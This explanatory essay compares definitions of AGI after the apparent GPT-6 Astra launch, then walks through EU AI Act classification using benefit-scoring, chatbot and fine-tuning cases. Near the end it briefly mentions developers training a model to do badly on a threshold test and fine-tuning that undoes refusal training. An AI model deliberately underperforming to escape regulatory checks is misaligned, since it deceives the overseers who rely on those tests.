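OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch materials did not declare that AGI had arrived. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here.

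Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". He runs Nvidia, which made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that "we've achieved AGI", but Fridman had defined AGI as AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang noted Fridman hadn't said the business must stay that valuable. If AGI existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about in September, unless Huang had a stricter definition in mind the second time, and he didn't give one.

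Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims made for AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and asked, as Fortune (2026) reported, whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The investment doesn't make Huang's claim false, but nobody can check the claim without a definition, so readers have only his judgement to go on. Marcus objected to the claim even though his first reaction to Astra, quoted in a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that the model looked "pretty impressive".

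The people who took a position meant quite different things by the term:

| Who | Verdict on Astra | What "AGI" meant |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Personally thinks OpenAI has reached it | By one account, systems "generally smarter than humans" |
| Huang | It has arrived | Not stated |
| Forrester, a consultancy | It is here but "barely competent" | Software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools |
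| ARC Prize | "We are not claiming that it is AGI" | The ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Sceptical | Matching all human cognitive abilities |
| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | Not on the public evidence | No definition is stable enough to judge by |

Even the first row is uncertain. The Next Web reports that Brockman used the "generally smarter" wording, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that neither he nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold.

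Walsh's standard is the hardest to meet, because one counterexample refutes a claim about all human abilities. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Forrester's standard is much easier. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes four stages of AGI, the first of which requires a system to act effectively within one domain under close supervision. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system that needs close supervision in one domain could therefore meet Forrester's standard but lack the autonomy and breadth that the Charter requires. To its credit, Forrester published its criteria a year before Astra, but it puts Astra just over the threshold on only two of the three, and collaboration is the weak one.

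ARC Prize had the most direct evidence. OpenAI's context management raised Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%, and in a run with it, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. This was not a new standard, since the foundation had said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

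Johnson objects to the definitions themselves. She asks which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. She also asks why economic value should be the threshold for general intelligence when it leaves out things like care and ethical judgement.

Later events haven't settled the disagreement. After OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* returned to the question and reported warnings that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimization. That description fits the ARC-AGI-3 result poorly, since neither harness contained anything about the games. In December, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing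 known in the universe, which raises all of Johnson's questions again.

### Narrow and general

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" began as a way to distinguish an ambition from the products on sale. By about 2000, people were calling chess programs and spam filters AI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a group of researchers who wanted to return to the field's original aims began planning a book in 2001 and couldn't agree on a title. After they rejected "Real AI", Shane Legg suggested adding the word "general". A few years later, they learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article about military technology.

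All AI at the time was "narrow", built for one task or a small family of tasks, as Deep Blue was for chess. No general system existed yet, and people imagined that the first one would be able to do roughly whatever a person can. "Narrow" therefore meant that a system had a small range, however skilled it was, while "general" implied both a wide range and at least human skill.

Language models separated breadth from reliability. A network that learns to predict text from a large part of the internet has to predict translations, legal arguments, recipes and computer code, and it gets somewhat better at all of them even though nobody designed it for any particular one. Early chatbots could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words, but they did many of them badly. They were too broad to count as narrow AI and too unreliable to count as general AI in the old sense, so a large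 and growing group of systems fit neither category.

AI models have improved, but they are still much better at some tasks than others. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, calls this "jagged AGI", which Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* explains as systems that are superhuman in some domains and unreliable in others. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. The two tests don't share a scale, so these scores don't prove that Astra is worse at workflows than at mathematics. But a mathematician and an office manager could easily reach opposite conclusions about how general it is.

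A looser definition of "general" includes language models again but makes the boundary less clear. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, calls an agent general if it "can work appropriately on a broad range of goals", and notes that people usually compare the range with a human's. Both "appropriately" and "broad" come in degrees, so a system needs a rating on each.

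### "Levels of AGI"

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such ratings in *Levels of AGI*. They separate performance, or how well a system does a task, from generality, or how many kinds of task it can do. A system is either narrow or general, and each kind can reach any of the performance levels. These were their examples at the time:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
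|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None by AI | Calculator software | Services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | None yet |
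| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues used "skilled adults" to mean people who have the relevant skill, so they compared a system's written English with that of fluent, literate English speakers. They used "general" to mean covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did worse at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues called them Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what people had usually meant by "AGI".

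The scheme rates what a system could do, not whether anyone has deployed it, and covers autonomy on a separate scale:

| Autonomy | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts of it |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals and coordinate their goals |
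| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does subtasks |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still use a capable system at a lower level. A player can use a Virtuoso chess engine as a Tool to check one move, for example. Unlike the performance levels, the autonomy scale therefore describes how someone uses a system.

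On this scheme, Astra is certainly general, because it can draft contracts, solve mathematical problems and operate a computer. It is at least Emerging AGI, but the published benchmarks don't provide the data needed to tell whether it is Competent AGI. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks and took about 40 minutes on each, but these figures don't show how it compares with skilled computer users. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, but it comes from ordinary members of the public playing unfamiliar games.

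Even with percentiles for a hundred tasks, someone would have to decide what share of tasks counts as "most", because Morris and colleagues don't say. Suppose Astra matched the median skilled adult on 70 of the 100. It would be Competent if "most" means more than half, and Emerging if it means nine in ten. Someone must also decide what counts as one task. Splitting a single entry for legal work into contracts, tax, patents and twenty other specialities could change the share a great deal without any change in Astra. The theorems about power also depend on a choice of measure.

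Astra's autonomy level is easier to give because it depends on how Astra is used. Astra is a Consultant when it answers a question about a spreadsheet, closer to an Expert when it fills in the spreadsheet itself and asks its user to settle doubtful entries, and an Agent when it does the whole job unattended.

### Ten domains worth ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set one threshold instead of several levels. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus was one of the many authors. To make the definition testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over decades from people's results on many kinds of test. They take ten broad abilities from it, adapt tests of each one for AI systems, and give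 each a maximum of ten percentage points:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating current information | 2 | 4 |
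| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Interpreting and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

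Because the total is a sum, it can hide a serious weakness. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would total 90%, yet it would forget each day's work by the next morning. It wouldn't count as AGI, since the definition requires the full range of abilities. Anyone deciding what to use a system for can learn more from its domain scores than from the total.

Each domain is worth at most ten points, so being far better than people at something adds nothing to the total. Astra's FrontierMath result is remarkable, but it adds no points over GPT-5, which already had full marks for mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 tests something like on-the-spot reasoning, in which GPT-5 was missing only three points. If Astra improved on GPT-5 only in these two areas, its total would be 60%.

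The real figure could be much higher. If Astra is no worse than GPT-5 in any domain, its total is between 57% and 100%, or at most 90% if it still scores zero on memory storage. Narrowing the range would require running Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on Astra, especially those for memory, vision, hearing and speed, because its headline benchmarks provide little evidence about these abilities.

Memory storage is the domain most likely to keep Astra from qualifying. Forrester observes that what Astra learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games was lost at the end of each run. A product could save notes to a file and show them to the model the next day, which would improve the AI system's memory without changing what the model had stored. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can create a false impression of generality. A buyer may not care where the system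 keeps its notes if it can find the right one.

Using a theory of human abilities also has a drawback. Psychologists have checked that people who do well on memory tests tend to remember things in daily life, but nobody has established that such connections between test scores and everyday performance hold for language models.

### Scoring the definitions

Definitions themselves can be better or worse at settling an argument. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, groups definitions of AGI into five families according to what they count as an achievement, plus a sixth position that refuses to set any threshold. A representative of each family then receives a rating of high, partial or low on five criteria:

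- Testable: does it lead to a test whose result competent people would agree on?
- General: does it require breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing the results?
- Autonomy: does it state whether a system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts?
- Comparison: does it specify whom or what the system must match?
- Stable: does the same rule give comparable results over time?

| Family and representative | Testable | General | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable |
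|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human test profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
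| No threshold | Low | – | – | – | – |

Aguilera Briones keeps an audit of each definition separate from its ratings, because a definition can be precise even if its author has an interest in the answer. The audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rule.

The main test of the framework was the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be certified only under the first family, and only if the chosen tasks were accepted as broad enough. Under the economic family, no verdict was possible without evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy. The rating under *Levels of AGI* was "Emerging", and the claim was not certified under either of the two highest-rated families.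 The claim sounds stronger than it is because the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a demanding definition, while the evidence covers only selected tasks.

Aguilera Briones doesn't conclude that the claim is false. Someone could reasonably reply that a system that does most of what educated adults are paid to do shouldn't also have to solve puzzles or have a human-like memory. But this is an argument for one definition over another, and its supporters should make it openly.

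One person chose the definitions, criteria and ratings, so the table is best read as a worked proposal. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and calls for independent raters. The criteria also suit one purpose, reaching a public verdict. False alarms might be acceptable in a definition meant to give early warning of danger, though they would be unacceptable in a contract.

Astra's results have since exposed a problem with the high mark Chollet's family got for testability. The family got that mark because it comes with concrete benchmarks, and the earlier claim failed under it because the best entry in a 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24%. A year later Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical person, and ARC Prize still didn't certify it as AGI. ARC Prize was right to be cautious, since its definition covers any skill a human can acquire and the benchmark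 covers only a set of games. But this means the high mark belongs to the benchmark rather than the definition, because a low score can show that a system falls short of Chollet's definition but no existing score can show that a system meets it.

### What the definition does to a forecast

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on how it is defined. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, has forecasts for two versions of AGI. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-based imitation game, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics test and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To count as the "first general AI system", a single system must pass a longer and more adversarial imitation game, score well on tests of expert knowledge and programming, and control a robot that can assemble a model car.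 In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first version and October 2032 for the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts that spring and got a median of 2050. Its much stricter definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition may not explain all of the 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050, because the forecasters were also different people who answered a few months earlier, and the institute combined their answers differently.

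The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability for that was 80%. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their estimate would not reach 50% until after 2050.

The two Metaculus forecasts are a better guide to how much the definition matters because they come from the same site and month, use the same method of combining answers, and have roughly the same number of forecasters. The comparison is imperfect because some people answer only one question and others may not update both. Still, it is reasonable to attribute most of the four-year difference to the second question's extra requirements, particularly the robot.

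The same group of people can give very different forecasts depending on how a question is worded. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both questions concern what machines could do, and an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every job. The definitions are nearly equivalent, so the 69-year gap probably comes more from how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation" than from a difference in what the definitions require.

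## How the EU AI Act divides AI systems

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, a product's legal class determines whether a company must test, register or label it. The company needs to know this before it launches the product. The Act first separates AI systems from other software. It then divides AI systems by use and, separately, the models inside them by how general and how capable they are.

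### What counts as an AI system

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to work with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce an output, such as a forecast, text, a suggestion or a decision. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system must have objectives, stated or unstated. It may keep learning after deployment but doesn't have to.

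Most of these conditions exclude very little. A thermostat is a machine that works without supervision towards an objective and changes the temperature of a room. What keeps an ordinary thermostat out is the word "infers". According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published that February and formally adopted in July, two families of techniques enable a system to infer. One is machine learning. The other is logic- and knowledge-based methods, which reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The guidelines then describe four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

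- basic data processing, such as a database query that finds everyone who bought a certain product last month;
- systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimization, "such as linear or logistic regression methods";
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions without having learned from data;
- simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

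The third exclusion seems to put a program much like Deep Blue outside the law's definition of AI. Yet the guidelines count search methods and expert systems as AI techniques. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says the examples appear to lack an obvious underlying logic, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) makes a similar complaint. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

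### Four tiers of use

Once a system counts as AI, the rules that apply to it depend mainly on its purpose. The Act bans some practices outright, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It sets demanding requirements for high-risk systems. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and to systems that generate text, images, audio or video. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems fall into none of these groups and face no regulatory requirements. However, Article 4 asks everyone who provides or deploys an AI system to support their staff's AI literacy.

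The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, such as some medical software, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. In the second, the system has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

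Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the key criterion is the provider's intended purpose, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program sold for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk before anyone has used it, and it stays high-risk even if a manager reviews every ranking, because human review doesn't change its purpose. A company also can't avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a product into several parts that look harmless. Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* (2026) says regulators should assess linked systems as a whole, including AI agents that coordinate their actions.

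A system can fall into more than one tier. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It added two prohibited practices, one covering child sexual abuse material and the other covering non-consensual, realistic intimate images of identifiable people. A provider breaks these bans by selling a system intended to produce such material, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. The same network could therefore be legal in a system with a good filter and illegal in a system without one.

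The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies from then |
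|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system, the duty on AI literacy and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans, and the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
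| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

### General-purpose models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for general-purpose models. Dividing systems by use works badly for a model that can draft emails, screen job applications and write computer code, because its developer can't know everything customers will do with it. The European Parliament and the member states therefore added rules for the models themselves.

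The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It sets stricter rules for models with systemic risk, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models or have an equivalent impact. Since these definitions contain no numbers, regulators use training compute as a guide. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer carries out.

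| Class | Compute figure | Legal status of the figure | Provider's main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Over 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, if the model can generate language, images or video | Indicator in non-binding guidelines | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| General-purpose with systemic risk | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Presumption in the Act | All of the above, plus evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |

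The European Commission announced the lower figure, for general-purpose models, in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the figure conflicts with the definition of a general-purpose model, the definition overrides it. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP only to transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose, because its range is too narrow. The higher figure, for systemic risk, is in Article 51 of the Act and has more force, but a provider can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the figure.

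A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, companies that don't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it instead use a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP if it doesn't.

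### A logistic regression that scores benefit claims

Suppose a public agency wants to identify benefit claims that may be fraudulent. It fits a logistic regression to thousands of past claims, each labelled honest or fraudulent. This statistical method assigns a weight to each fact about a claim and turns the weighted sum *z* into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

For example, the fitted sum might be *z* = −3 + 1.2 × (changes of address) + 0.8 × (late documents). Someone who has moved twice and sent one document late then has *z* = 0.2, which gives a 55% probability of fraud. If the agency suspends payments above 50%, this person loses their income while it investigates.

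It isn't clear whether this program is an AI system. It learned from labelled examples, and the Commission's guidelines treat this technique, supervised learning, as a standard AI technique. Their example is an email filter trained on messages that people have marked as spam, and such a filter can be a logistic regression. But the guidelines also list logistic regression among the exclusions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that systems based on logistic regression were excluded, while Data Protection Report wrote only that they could be.

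A narrower reading fits the guidelines' examples better. In those examples, machine learning speeds up an established calculation, for weather simulation or satellite bandwidth allocation, while the agency's program judges people. But the guidelines also suggest that many years of established use may indicate mere "basic data processing", and statisticians have used logistic regression for decades. The 2021 proposal would have avoided the problem because its definition, quoted in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023), listed "statistical approaches" alongside machine learning and logic-based methods.

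If the program is an AI system, it is high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits or to reduce or withdraw those benefits. The exception for low-risk systems does not apply, because the program profiles claimants. An agency that built the program itself would be both its provider and its deployer. As provider, it would have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the program, show that it meets the requirements and register it. As deployer, it would have to assign competent people to oversee the program, tell claimants about it and assess its effects on their fundamental rights.

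These duties apply to a new program from 2 December 2027. If the agency is already using the program by then, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless a significant design change brings the deadline forward. If the program isn't an AI system, the Act imposes no duties, although data protection and equality law still apply.

A small neural network trained on the same claims would clearly be an AI system, yet it might produce almost identical scores and make the same mistakes about claimants. Excluding simple methods keeps many harmless spreadsheets and forecasts outside the Act, but a method's simplicity is a poor guide to whether it can harm people, because a simple formula can wrongly stop someone's benefits as easily as a complicated one.

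### A customer chatbot built on a bought model

When an electricity company pays a developer for access to a large language model and uses it to build a chatbot that answers questions about bills, the two divisions apply to different companies. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the developer keeps the duties for the model, and the company that integrates it takes on the duties for the AI system.

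A chatbot about bills is subject to transparency duties. Customers must be told they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious. The chatbot's text must also carry a machine-readable mark showing that a machine generated it, with some exceptions. The first duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The second applies from the same date to new chatbots, and from 2 December 2026 to those already on the market.

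If the company's personnel department uses the same chatbot to sift job applications, the chatbot's purpose changes even though its parameters don't, and recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that an organization that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it did no development work. The personnel department might therefore trigger the Act's heaviest duties just by writing a new prompt. Article 25 requires the previous provider to help the new one with documentation and technical access, unless the previous provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

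The same model can therefore fall under several sets of duties. Its developer has the duties for general-purpose models, while transparency duties apply to its use in customer service and high-risk duties to its use in recruitment. This is awkward for companies, but it makes sense if duties should depend on the harm a mistake could do, since wrongly rejecting a job applicant could do more harm than giving a customer a wrong answer about a bill. The weak point is that the Act relies on intended purpose, which the provider itself describes, and the provider may not find out that a customer is using the system for something else.

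The Omnibus also made supervision depend on who developed the system. If one company, or several companies in the same group, built both the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the chatbot. A national authority would supervise the electricity company's chatbot instead, even if it did the same thing.

### A heavily fine-tuned open model

In the third case, a company downloads a model whose developer has published its parameters. The model has 70 billion parameters, and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training a transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the original training used about 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is well above the indicator for general-purpose models but below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

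The company trains all the parameters on another 100 billion tokens of legal documents, about as much text as a million books. This adds only 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 1/150 of the original compute, so the company doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model. It would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to pass the one-third threshold.

If the developer had kept its training details secret and the company couldn't estimate them, the company would use the fallback threshold of a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The same training run would exceed that threshold, so the company would count as a provider even though the fine-tuned model would be the same.

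Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the threshold for fine-tuning applies only to companies other than the original developer. Later training by the original developer is part of the same model's life cycle. A version that used 50% more compute would therefore count as a new model only if another company made it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high compute threshold on the grounds that most fine-tuning and minor modifications should not give companies the duties of a provider. Even above the threshold, the duties normally cover only the modification, so a company would document its own extra training and data. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicating paperwork, but compute is a weak measure of how much a model has changed. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests,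 which may change its risks more than training it on a million law books would. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that significant changes call for case-by-case assessment, so regulators may have some room to act below the threshold.

The division by use still applies to whatever the company builds. If the company sells the legal model as a tool to help judges interpret the law, that use is listed in Annex III, so the tool may be high-risk even though the company isn't the provider of a general-purpose model.

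### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable. This was a good rule of thumb when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable at most tasks. OpenAI seems to have gained more by training a smaller model further, particularly in reasoning, than by making the model bigger.

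The estimate shows that ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order. It doesn't show that the presumption misclassified either model, since both were probably above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build models as capable as today's systemic-risk models with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer. GPT-5, for instance, multiplied far better when it could reason for longer, with no extra training.

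The regulator's case for using compute anyway is that a developer can estimate it while planning the training run, long before anyone can test the finished model. According to a recital to the Act, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only once it is on the market. By then, it would be too late to require safety work before release. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson called the criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward and said companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether their models are covered.

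A threshold based on test scores would also have problems. If the threshold were 90% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would be above it with one harness and below it with the other. Developers could also stay below the threshold by choosing a weak harness or training a model to do badly on the test.

Compute is therefore better as a trigger for closer examination than as a definition of dangerous models. The Act mostly uses it that way, because providers can contest the presumption, the Commission can designate models below the threshold, and Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. But a wrong presumption of risk is easier to correct than a missed risk, because providers have reason to contest the presumption and little reason to draw attention to a risky model below the threshold.

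### The switch, the ladder and the matrix

Mökander and colleagues reviewed attempts to classify AI systems for governance and found that each used one of three approaches. A "switch" separates AI from everything else, a "ladder" ranks systems by risk, and a "matrix" describes them on several dimensions. They propose that a good classification should be fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. The three approaches meet these criteria to different degrees:

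| Approach | Example | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The Act's definition of an AI system | Gives a yes or no, so people know whether to read further | Treats near-identical systems differently at the boundary and says nothing about risk |
| Ladder | The Act's tiers of use | Matches duties to possible harm | A system can move up or down when its use changes, and people must agree on how to rank harms |
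| Matrix | The OECD framework | Records differences that a single ranking hides | Takes more information and judgement, and doesn't by itself say what anyone must do |

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published its framework for classifying AI systems in 2022. The framework describes each system on five dimensions: the people and environment it affects, its economic context, its data and input, its model, and its task and output. Someone classifying the benefit scorer would record that claimants can't opt out and that the scorer serves a public agency with a critical function, uses structured personal records, has a model that learned from data, and outputs a prediction. The first two facts explain most of the danger, and neither depends on whether logistic regression counts as AI.

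The framework's detail is also a drawback for legislators. If each of its five dimensions had only three possible values, there would be 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, combinations, and somebody would have to decide which duties went with each. A law based on the framework would still need thresholds, as would one based on profiles of AI agents. The Act's combination of a yes-or-no test and ranked tiers is therefore easier to enforce, though it discards information that a matrix would keep.

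The Omnibus has since added a small matrix to the Act to help authorities identify which outside bodies are competent to check which high-risk systems. Some of these systems need such a check before they go on the market. The technology matters here as well as the use, because an inspector who understands medical devices may know nothing about language models. The new Annex XIV has 11 codes for kinds of regulated product, three for biometric uses and eight for underlying technologies. Pairing each product or biometric code with a technology code gives 14 × 8, or 112, combinations.

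The new codes have boundary problems too. One covers systems based on "symbolic AI", expert systems, search and optimization, which makes it even harder to justify excluding a chess program that uses search from the definition. Another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". But most of today's AI agents run on general-purpose language models, which have their own code, so a literal reading would exclude most agents from the code that mentions them.

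## How often research leaves "AI" unspecified

Unlike lawmakers, who have to define AI to regulate it, researchers can publish a finding about "AI" without saying what kind of system they studied. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 on AI in government, and could not determine what kind of system 50 of them were about.

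### Which distinctions matter

People who study government don't need a full technical description of every system, so Rystrøm and colleagues propose a rule for how much detail to give. A technical distinction between two systems is necessary if the systems have different implications for public values, and unnecessary if they don't. They consider five values, which amount to these questions:

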